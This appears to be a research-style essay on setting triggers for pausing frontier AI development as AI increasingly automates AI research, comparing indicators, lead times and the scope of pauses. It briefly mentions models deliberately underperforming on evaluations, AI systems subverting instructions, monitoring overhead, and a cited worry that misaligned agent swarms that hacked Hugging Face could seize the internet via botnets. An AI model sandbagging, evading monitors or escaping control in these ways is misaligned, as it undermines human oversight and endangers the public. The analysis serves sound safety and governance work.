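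The need for human help may not limit automation much. If a researcher steps in twice for ten minutes each time during a six-hour task, the task counts as needing help, even though it took 20 minutes of human time instead of six hours. The number of interventions can also fall simply because people have stopped checking. Human minutes per finished task, at a given level of difficulty, would measure automation better, provided that someone also checks the quality of the results.

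### Research judgement

OpenAI's account suggests that AI has so far done little of the work of judging which ideas to pursue. If so, by Amdahl's law, that work limits how much AI can speed up research overall, and tests of research judgement should give early warning that the limit is about to lift.

Anthropic tested this by checking whether Claude could pick a better next step than the researcher had at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Picking one good step is easier than choosing a project that will occupy a team for months. The test also covers only difficult moments, where the human choice may have been unusually weak.

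In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, AI would have matched the best experts around June 2026.

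This result bears on progress more directly than most because choosing better experiments can relieve a shortage of compute, which adding agents can't do. If a company's experiments became 2.3 times as informative for the same compute and nothing else changed, algorithms would improve about 1.5 times as fast and the multiplier would be about 1.26. This assumes that Opus 5.5 would beat the company's own researchers by as much as it beat the recruited experts, and that they would let it choose the experiments. Eight tasks is also a small sample, and a developer could train its models on similar tasks or have them do badly on purpose. An evaluator using *TasteVal* for a trigger would need fresh, secret tasks and access to unreleased models.

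### How much AI speeds up staff

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others, then compare how long the tasks take. METR has run such studies on software developers, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that many developers now refuse to work without AI, which makes it hard to collect times for the tasks where AI is forbidden. People who use AI also work so differently that time spent on a task has become a poor measure of productivity. METR thinks that AI is increasingly making developers more productive, but that this study design can no longer measure the gain reliably.

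A frontier developer could still order its staff to take part in the trial, but it would have to give up the AI's help on part of its research. That help becomes more valuable as automation advances, so resistance to the trial would grow for much the same reason as resistance to a pause.

Surveys are easier to run. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview gave them about four times their usual output, though tokenfeed reports that the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Informal reports in November put the figure at about 12 times. Even if both numbers are too high, the rise may be real, as long as people exaggerate by about the same factor each time. But once a high answer could lead to a pause, staff who own shares would have a reason to give a lower one.

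### The pace of progress itself

Only a measure of progress can show whether this activity is having an effect, and METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is the best available. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

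The measure lags because outsiders usually see only released models, and because it takes several models to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good release. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when Anthropic's recent internal models were included. If a company finishes a major model every three months and three models are enough to establish a trend, the acceleration can be confirmed six to nine months after it starts. On the faster of the two curves fitted earlier, the multiplier rises from 1.7 to 4 in about seven months.

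A company can also present the same evidence in different ways. In August, Anthropic publicly claimed a speedup below two. That was defensible, because Brinsa reports that its private central estimate was just under two and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also privately said that a speedup above two was plausible. When a trigger is this close to the current value, someone other than the company should judge whether it has been reached.

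### Perplexity as a shared limit

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed a different kind of measure. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is lower when the model predicts better.

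According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and the model that scored 0.76 gave it about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability reaches about 50%, but he can't predict what they will be.

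OpenAI's chief scientist proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a method that succeeds today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he names neither a first limit nor a date.

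Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before the model has done any research. It is also a single number that doesn't depend on how the company divides work between people and AI.

Comparing the number across companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each get a total score of 910 on the same passage. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, their averages are 0.91 and 0.70. The second company's model would then appear to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) warns that a naive comparison would put Anthropic at this disadvantage because it uses many more tokens per word.

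Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. Developers would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI admits that it has little unseen text of its own to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its published curve is partly due to how it was measured.

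A more serious problem is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time, OpenAI's models improved mostly through later training, including training in step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity trigger set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 could have remained inactive through nearly all of that progress.

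Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this by fitting 19 open reasoning models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index to their release dates and their perplexity, corrected for differences in tokens. At the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If that ratio holds for closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect could be smaller because developers who can't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

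Developers could also game perplexity. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to make a model's perplexity worse while hardly affecting the abilities anyone cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures are easier to game. He may be right about accidental gaming, but a company facing a pause has a motive to game the measure deliberately.

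Even an honest perplexity score can mislead, because a lower score doesn't guarantee a better model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models, a confident model must get some inputs wrong with almost no effect on its perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much research AI is doing, which is a simpler objection to using it as a trigger about research automation. It belongs beside the other indicators, as an early sign that a much stronger model is on the way.

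### Two proposals for tracking automation

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two thresholds on the way to full automation, following a workshop of 20 experts. A developer reaches the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and engineers.

This definition can be converted into a speedup. If output is proportional to staff, and agents multiply each person's output by *x*, giving up the agents would reduce output by a share 1 − 1/*x*, and the layoffs would reduce it by half. These losses are equal when *x* is 2, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.2, so this is an early threshold. Anthropic has very probably passed it, since by the same conversion a multiplier of 1.7 requires nearly six times the research labour.

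The second threshold comes much later. A developer reaches it when AI agents could quickly, for example within a year, improve enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues say AI may never reach this threshold. Nobody could safely confirm by experiment that AI had reached it, so a trigger based on it would depend on forecasts.

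For the first threshold, Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code AI agents write, whether agents can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. These indicators all have the faults already described. Clymer and colleagues themselves call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. By that estimate, a company that started in April 2025, when they wrote, would not have been ready by the end of 2026.

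*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of 14 metrics. Some cover the extent of automation, such as the number of researchers, how a company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. Others cover human control, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often they subvert their instructions. Under the proposal, companies would also compare how much AI is speeding up safety research and capabilities research.

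Outsiders can estimate a few of these, mainly headcount and compute use, from public sources. For more sensitive ones, the proposal suggests confidential reports to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would protect trade secrets but couldn't show that a particular company had reached its trigger.

How researchers spend their time may be the most promising of the 14 for an early trigger. If AI doesn't help with some part of the work, that part takes as many hours per project as before, while the rest takes fewer. If that part took a share *u* of researchers' time before automation and takes a share *v* now, labour as a whole has become *v*/*u* times faster. In the earlier example, the part AI didn't help with went from 10 hours in 100 to 10 hours in 19, or from 10% to 53%, which gives the same speedup of 5.3.

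An auditor could check such records without learning what the research was about. But the records must be compared with a baseline from before automation, and few companies are likely to have kept one. The estimate would also be too high if AI gives people more results to review, because that part of the work would have grown.

### Which indicators are still early

By the end of 2026 most of these indicators had already passed any level that would count as early.

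| Indicator | Latest value | Main weakness | Past an early level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent labour at OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, August | Counts running time, not results | Yes |
| Code written by AI at Anthropic | Over 90%, September | Almost no room to rise | Yes |
| Research led by AI at Anthropic | 26%, August | Anthropic's own models do the rating | Probably |
| Help needed on 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI | In over half of successes, mid-2026 | Can fall because people stop checking | No |
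| Research judgement (*TasteVal*) | 2.3 times the best experts, October | Only eight tasks | Yes |
| Speedup reported by Anthropic's staff | About 12 times, November | People judge it poorly | Yes |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About 1.9 times the earlier pace, October | Slow to confirm; evidence redacted | Yes |
| Log-perplexity at OpenAI | Below 0.8, November | Leaves out later training | No agreed level |

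If the multiplier at Anthropic is already 1.7, it is too late to set a trigger there that fires below 1.5, but a new trigger can still use an indicator that will move before the next large increase. By Amdahl's law, that increase depends on the work people still do themselves, which at the leading companies is mostly choosing what to study and interpreting the results. The most useful indicators at those companies are now the share of research AI leads, the share of planning it does, and how much human time each finished project takes. A developer further behind could still use agent labour or code as indicators, though perhaps not for long, since it can buy research tools that the leaders took years to develop.

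A combination of indicators would be more reliable than any single one. Suppose a company watches three indicators, each with an 80% chance of firing when it should and a 20% chance of firing when it shouldn't. If their errors are independent and the trigger requires any two of them, it fires correctly about 90% of the time and falsely about 10%. Requiring all three would cut false alarms to under 1% but would miss nearly half the real cases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also argues for combining metrics, because one can make up for another's weaknesses.

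In practice the errors will be correlated. Agent labour, code and spending all rise together when a company gives its staff better tools, so three indicators of that kind provide little more information than one. A better set would combine a record of how people work, a test of research judgement and a measure of the pace of progress. At least one should come from an evaluator with access to unreleased models, because a company that wants to avoid a pause can lower several of the indicators it reports as easily as one.

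## Setting the trigger level and the lead time

A developer turns an indicator into a trigger by choosing the level at which to act, and the right level depends on how long the developer takes to react. To set it, the developer works back from the point where it would have to give up too much to be expected to pause, allowing time to measure the indicator, report the result, decide what it means and stop the work. The lead time between the trigger and that point has to be longer than these delays combined.

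### Counting back from the deadline

Suppose a developer would refuse to pause once its closest rival's progress multiplier had reached 3. A rival on the faster of the two curves fitted earlier to Anthropic's figures would reach 3 in April 2027, and a rival on the slower curve would reach it in September.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the frontier, has plausible figures for most of the delays. A developer that adopted it would update an outside auditor every three to six months and publish its full test reports within two weeks of approving them and releasing the model. It would halt development if, four weeks after testing began, it still couldn't confirm that its security matched the model's capabilities.

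The totals below use those figures, with two weeks for reporting and four for deciding, and add two weeks to wind down running jobs. They assume the worst case, in which the indicator crosses its trigger level the day after a report.

| Time between reports | Total delay | Latest safe crossing, faster curve | Latest safe crossing, slower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | August 2026 | January 2027 |
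| 3 months | 5 months | November 2026 | April 2027 |
| 1 month | 3 months | January 2027 | June 2027 |

On the faster curve, a company that reports every six months needed its trigger to fire last August. The wait for the next report is the longest delay in the first two rows and probably the easiest to shorten. Stopping is faster, as OpenAI showed when it halted much of its work at once in July. Four weeks for a decision seems about right, though there is little evidence. Twenty days after disclosing that it had met its threshold, Anthropic announced that it was slowing some work, though it did not present the slowdown as a consequence.

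Outside measurement can take longer. METR's staff spent August to October assessing Anthropic, and a team that started from scratch each time could add two months to every row. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes avoiding this delay with embedded evaluators, who are independent but have roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed to hosting them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that auditors check the figures.

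The pause may also have to end before the deadline, because a board that is free to resume early may do so when another month of pausing becomes too expensive. For a three-month pause, every date in the table would then move three months earlier.

AI may also become dangerous before pausing becomes prohibitive. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly aligned as the ones that hacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That period, March to September 2027, is nearly the same as the one in which the rival's multiplier would reach 3. A trigger timed only to take effect before pausing becomes prohibitive would leave almost no time to build safeguards against such a swarm.

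### How far a share can move between reports

The share of Anthropic's research led by AI, as rated by the company's own models, rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it is better to extrapolate the odds, meaning the ratio of AI-led work to the rest. These rose from 1:99 to 26:74, a 35-fold increase in six months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the share would reach about 67% after three more months and 92% after six. A company that reported in August and again in February would publish 26% and then 92%, so most of the rise would happen between the two reports.

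Suppose that once AI leads 80% of the research, pausing means giving up too much. The trigger could then be no higher than 40% with monthly reports, which result in three months of delay, 17% with quarterly reports, and about 3% with half-yearly reports. At 3%, small errors in the ratings could set off the trigger.

All this is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it relies on a curve drawn through two points, and Anthropic described the earlier one only as under 1%. If the true figure was half a percent, the same method gives 75% after three months instead of 67%. The trend would break if AI turned out to be bad at the research that people still lead, such as choosing what to study, and the share might then level off far below 100%. It would also break if Anthropic ran short of compute for its agents or kept its newest models out of research for longer. A new version of the model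 that does the rating could shift the figure suddenly, and a much better research model could make it rise faster than the curve.

On the illustrative curve, Anthropic's share passed 40% in September, so none of these levels would still give it enough warning. A developer in that position can instead set a date, which needs no measurement and is hard to game. Lifland separates pacing that depends on a condition from pacing that doesn't, and a date is the second kind. According to Reed, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has a similar answer for governments wondering when to slow the race. He says the careful time to do it has passed, but doing it now would still be useful.

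A developer with a lower share can still use a trigger level but should add a forecast. In METR's template, the company regularly estimates when it will cross each threshold and warns its chief executive and staff beforehand. A trigger could fire as soon as the company expects to cross a threshold before its next report, or on a fixed date if nothing has set it off by then.

### False alarms and broken promises

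An early trigger will sometimes stop work over a danger that never comes. A late trigger avoids this, but the developer may be less likely to honour it.

Let danger follow the early signal with probability 0.4, and let averting it be worth 100. An early pause costs 10, and the developer honours the early trigger 70% of the time. The trigger is then worth

0.7 × (0.4 × 100 − 10) = 21

The developer loses 40 from a late pause, but only when the danger is real. If it honours the late trigger with probability *h*, the trigger is worth 0.4 × *h* × (100 − 40), or 24*h*. This exceeds 21 only if *h* is above 87.5%.

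| Assumptions | Value of early trigger | Value of late trigger | Late trigger wins if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger follows with probability 0.4 | 21 | 24*h* | 87.5% |
| Danger follows with probability 0.15 | 3.5 | 9*h* | 39% |
| Probability 0.4, but an early pause secures half the benefit | 7 | 24*h* | 29% |

Lowering the probability to 0.15 makes the signal less reliable. Seventeen of every 20 early pauses would be false alarms, and the developer would lose 10 on each. The late trigger also becomes less valuable, since there is less danger to avert, but it produces no false alarms, so the developer needs to honour it only 39% of the time for it to be worth more than the early trigger.

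In the third row, the signal is as good as in the first, but the pause is less useful. It might end before the dangerous models exist, or start when safety researchers have little to work with. The early trigger is then worse than a late one, even though the developer honours the late one less than a third of the time.

If both things go wrong, the early trigger is worth −1.75, and the developer would do better with no trigger. The early trigger is better than even a late one that the developer always honours if danger follows the signal more than 70% of the time and the pause secures the full benefit.

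Nobody knows *h*. One promise was withdrawn and another was partly kept, so there is little reason to expect 87.5%, but 29% or 39% seems possible. The fact that a later pause would mean giving up more is therefore not enough to justify an early trigger. The signal also has to be fairly reliable, and there has to be something useful to do during the pause.

### Whether a pause can come too early

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, when people first called for one, because there was nothing useful to do with it. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes today's models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly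 reduce the risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a more general version of this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The reason, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, is that safety research probably advances fastest just after the real system exists, because researchers can then study and test it.

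In Bostrom's figures, the best delay depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces the risk. If launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and safety work reduces that risk by 50% a year, the best delay is 2.6 years. At 10% a year, it is about eight months. At 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is best to launch immediately.

These are good reasons not to have stopped in 2023, but they are weaker objections to a trigger written now. Amodei himself thinks the models are now worth studying. Some of the work never needed advanced models. In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky pointed out that information security could take years to build up. He would have had the whole world pause then if it had been up to him, but he was less sure about a partial pause. Bostrom's plan also assumes a clear gap between building a system and deploying it, but a company that automates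 its research uses each model to help develop the next one long before any public release.

Stopping at the last moment also requires knowing when that is. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting until then to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. Häggström adds fog that hides the edge. Grace (2026), in *AI pause*, argues that nobody can stop at the exact second it becomes important, and that by the time people are confident the models are dangerous, it will be very late to begin.

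One of Grace's readers replied that the American government could shut down most domestic development quickly and settle the details afterwards. OpenAI's stoppages suggest that a single company can also stop quickly. Agreeing to stop takes longer, so the case for an early trigger is strongest when several companies or countries have to stop together.

#### Lost benefits and lost ground

People would also die during a delay who might otherwise have been saved. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which superintelligence might cure. If it would have saved all of them, a three-month delay would mean about 15 million deaths, or roughly 0.2% of everyone alive. By this rough count, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A pause that achieves anything should easily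 do that, but a pause with nothing to study might not. The required reduction would be even smaller if we counted future generations, which Bostrom leaves out.

A pause by one company deprives the world of much less than this, because its rivals will deliver most of the same benefits at nearly the same time, but the company loses ground to them. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), distinguishes "burning a lead", which lasts only as long as the lead does, from dropping out of the race, which leaves the remaining companies to create the same risks. He also warns that restraint can let authoritarian governments gain ground, and that chips and ideas may pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards. Leicht, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, and prefers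 adjusting the speed.

Parrack (2026) replies to this at the level of countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research, and that compute matters more as AI does more of the work. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including a collapse of export controls. Westover adds that much Chinese progress comes from following American work closely, so it would slow if American progress did. But neither point helps Anthropic keep up with OpenAI. For a single company, losing ground remains a serious objection to any long pause that its rivals don't join, whether it starts early or late.

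A developer might also get much of the benefit without pausing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves compute from its customers to safety research without slowing capability research. Doing this mostly at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also slows capability research. They come from a calibrated model, not observations, but they suggest comparing a pause with what the same sacrifice could achieve in other ways. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also speeds up capabilities.

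#### When nothing happens after a pause

A false alarm may make the next pause harder. Grace describes people who think a company or government has limited "pausing credit" and should save it for the moment that matters. They also fear a public backlash if a costly pause turns out to have been unnecessary.

The invented numbers can include this effect. An honoured false alarm happens with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Suppose each one lowers the chance that the developer honours its next early trigger from 70% to 50%, which cuts that trigger's value from 21 to 15. The expected loss is 0.42 × 6, or about 2.5, so the break-even point for a late trigger falls from 87.5% to 77%. This weakens the case for an early trigger but doesn't overturn it. The loss would be larger if a false alarm made several later promises harder to keep.

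Grace thinks instead that an early pause would make a later one more likely. She argues that many people don't support a pause because they believe it is impossible, and that doing it once would prove them wrong and leave the arrangements in place for next time. Her readers were divided. One compared it to the pandemic, which left people better equipped scientifically but perhaps less willing to accept restrictions again. Another put the odds that she is right at about even. OpenAI stopped some work in July and August and then stopped work again in September, which fits Grace's view slightly better. But all these interruptions followed real security incidents, so they don't show how a company behaves after a false alarm.

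### Tripwires, buffers and early-warning tests

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) sets out five criteria for a tripwire, his term for a capability that should prompt burdensome precautions. The capability must have a plausible way to cause harm. The precautions must be hard to put in place, since a company could adopt easy ones immediately. The potential damage must be very large, with at least a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of the capability must be clear enough to guide the design of a test, and the capability must be able to emerge fairly soon.

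Research automation is one of the six tripwires Karnofsky proposes. AI would cross it by doing all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar cost, or by dramatically accelerating progress compared with 2022–2024. The first condition would be met far too late for the lead times calculated above, and the second probably would be too. An early sign, such as AI leading 17% of the research, fails Karnofsky's test of damage because it harms nobody by itself. It works better as a warning that the tripwire is near. Karnofsky also uses capabilities as warnings, leaving several off his list because another one would give early warning of them.

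He would also pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a company could in principle run. For a weapons tripwire, that might mean having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Because such tests are slow and expensive, companies would mostly use cheaper ones that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. A model that fails a cheaper test almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

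Cheap tests therefore miss few dangers but raise many false alarms. If a cheap test triggered a pause automatically, the result might well resemble the second row of the table, where danger follows only 15% of the time. It makes more sense for a cheap test to trigger a harder one, as long as the lead time allows for both.

In METR's template, the developer leaves a buffer by setting its benchmark thresholds well below the scores of human experts. It repeats the full tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute. Before training a larger model, the developer must also persuade an outside reviewer that the new model will not cross a dangerous threshold without the right safeguards.

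A buffer fixed in compute gets shorter in time as research speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. At twice that pace it takes 3.8 months, and at four times that pace it takes 1.9 months, which is less than the three months of delay that remain even with monthly reports. The developer should therefore set a buffer for research automation in months and recalculate it whenever its estimate of the pace changes.

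### One trigger or several

A single early trigger is easy to explain and hard to evade unnoticed. A series of triggers starts with precautions that impose little burden and adds more demanding ones as the evidence gets stronger.

A ladder is better than pausing at once when the first signal is weak, but a strong signal justifies going straight to the pause. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the early signal leads only to a harder test, and running the test means a loss of 1. The test rules out three-quarters of the false alarms but also wrongly rules out a tenth of the real dangers, and the time it takes raises the loss from pausing from 10 to 12. If the developer still honours the pause 70% of the time, the ladder is worth 19.9 when danger follows the signal with probability 0.4, slightly less than the 21 for pausing at once. When that probability is 0.15, the ladder is worth 5.5, compared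 with 3.5 for pausing at once.

The ladder below would suit a developer whose AI still leads little of its research. If the odds of AI leading a given piece of research grew as they did at Anthropic, the AI-led share would rise from 10% to 40% in three months, which leaves time to run the harder tests.

| Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|
| None: in force from the start | Monthly audited readings, and a waiting period before new models do AI research |
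| AI leads 10% of the research | An outside evaluator runs harder tests, and the company rehearses a stop |
| AI leads 40% and a different kind of indicator agrees, or a fixed date arrives | A limited pause |
| A model passes the hardest test, or the multiplier reaches 3 | A full halt until the company has an adequate safety case |

Measures that start immediately can leave more time for the later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout the acceleration. Delaying a training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue.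 All three estimates are highly uncertain. A developer's lead time also depends on how fast its rivals are moving, so a waiting period it adopts alone gains it little.

Another advantage of acting now is that outsiders can see it. Westover argues that a company's promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, but that making a real sacrifice today shows the company is serious and makes it easier for others to join.

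Each level added to a ladder gives the company another definition to argue about, and the company can use meeting the easier requirements as an excuse for never meeting the harder ones. Anthropic dropped the lower of its two research thresholds just as its models approached it. A developer making fast progress can also pass two levels between reports, so the rules should say that the requirements of the highest level reached apply immediately, even if the company has not finished meeting those of the levels below.

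## Deciding what stops and what lets work resume

A developer that promises "a limited pause" can choose which work to stop, and will probably pick the work it minds losing least. It could stop its largest training runs, reinforcement learning, the use of its newest models for research, some of the computing used for automated research, or only the public release of new models. These options differ greatly in how much they slow research automation.

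### What a pause can cover

Suppose a developer and its closest rival are equally advanced, and both have a progress multiplier of 1.7. If the developer stops all work for three months and the rival's pace stays constant, the developer falls behind by 5.1 months of ordinary progress. If it stops only some of its work, it still makes some progress and falls less far behind. The estimates below assume, as before, that algorithms supply half of ordinary progress and that labour and compute matter equally for finding better algorithms.

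| What stops for three months | Multiplier that remains | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of new models | 1.7 | None in research |
| The largest training runs | 1.2 or more | Up to 1.5 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.85 or more | Up to 2.6 months |
| Research use of models less than six months old | About 1.2 | 1.5 months |
| Half the compute for experiments and research agents | About 1.1 | 1.8 months |
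| All development | 0 | 5.1 months |

At a multiplier of 1.7, larger training runs contribute 0.5 and better algorithms contribute 1.2, so stopping the runs can remove at most 0.5. A short delay removes much less, because researchers keep finding improvements during the delay and use them when the run starts. This is why Lifland expects so little from a six-week delay.

The figure for reinforcement learning comes from Ivanov's finding that open models made about half their yearly gains without getting better at predicting text. Other kinds of training also contributed to those gains, so pausing only reinforcement learning would cut progress by at most about half.

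Keeping the newest models out of research affects automation most directly. Westover suggests a lag of six months. In November 2026, this would have left a company with its models from May, when the multiplier was perhaps 1.2, although staff have since learned to get more out of AI agents. A fixed lag slows a company more when models improve faster. If the multiplier doubled every six months, a company with a six-month lag would work at about half the pace of a rival without one. As an alternative, Westover suggests banning any model made after January 2026 from AI research, which would become stricter every month because the cutoff stays fixed.

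Limiting compute affects both the experiments and the AI agents that run them. Halving it for both would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress, or slow it a little less if people took over some of the agents' work. Westover would consider cutting research compute to 10% of what companies spend on it at the end of 2026, or to zero. A company could lose fairly little money from such a limit if it has enough customers to use the spare chips.

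### Stopping only public release

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI treats research, use by its own staff and public release as separate stages. Halting public release does not stop the other two, which are the stages in which AI helps build its successors.

This already happens on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that staff were trying out on long tasks. The model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step of its training. The new schedule significantly improved the result on a public benchmark for training small language models, and people outside the company built on it to set several later records.

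Halting release could even speed up the company's research, since chips that would have served the new model to customers can run research agents instead. Westover adds that halting release does nothing to prevent theft of the model or the recipe for making it. It also leaves the public less aware of what the strongest models can do. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

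A release halt is also expensive and does little to slow research. After three months, the best model that customers can buy from the company is as far behind as if the company had stopped all work. The company catches up as soon as it can release again, but by then it may have lost some customers. There are still good reasons to hold back a model that criminals could misuse, and doing so may slow rivals that would have copied it or bought it as a research tool. But a company that responds to a research-automation trigger only by delaying a release hardly slows the automation. Of the measures Anthropic announced in November, the 14-day wait before a new model does research targets automation most directly.

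### When compute moves to other models

OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on narrow pauses in *Research acceleration*. OpenAI reports that in the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August 2026, the number of GPUs (the chips used for training) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

If Astra-class models had 100 units of compute before the restriction, they lost about 59 and the other classes gained about 50. That gain was 17.2% of the other classes' original compute, so they must have started with about 293 units. Total compute therefore fell by about 2%, from about 393 units to about 384.

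A pause limited to one model can keep that model under control while the company does almost as much work as before. How much it slows research depends on how useful the other models are. OpenAI lost about 2% of the value of this work if an hour of computing on another model is worth as much to research as an hour on Astra, and about 14% if it is worth half as much. OpenAI did not publish anything that could be used to estimate the true ratio.

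OpenAI concludes that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive and will shift to other uses. That is probably right, but one week is weak evidence for how much will shift. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. The company had already cut back sharply in July, and most of the Astra-class compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing new safeguards, so research use was not at a normal level before the fall. Teams were also restarting work they had stopped in July, so some of the 17.2% rise might have happened without any restriction on Astra. OpenAI writes only that the pattern is consistent with substitution.

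A longer pause could have a different effect, because researchers might run out of useful experiments on older models or get better at moving their work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the data came from a company that wanted its restriction to work. A company that resented a pause would presumably look harder for ways around it.

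The obvious remedy is to limit research compute across all models instead of restricting one named model. Moving work between models would then not let the company do more research. The company could still describe research as something else, so the limit would depend on somebody checking how it uses its chips.

### A full stop, a slower pace or stricter precautions

Stricter precautions slow a developer the least. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers (inference is running a model, during or after training). If that overhead applied to all of a developer's agents and experiments, and the developer had no spare chips, it would run about a sixth less of each. Its multiplier would fall from 1.7 to 1.5, putting it 0.6 months behind its rival after three months. This calculation leaves out the engineering work, and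 OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had involved "great cost and delays". A company can keep such precautions in place for years, but they give safety researchers little extra time.

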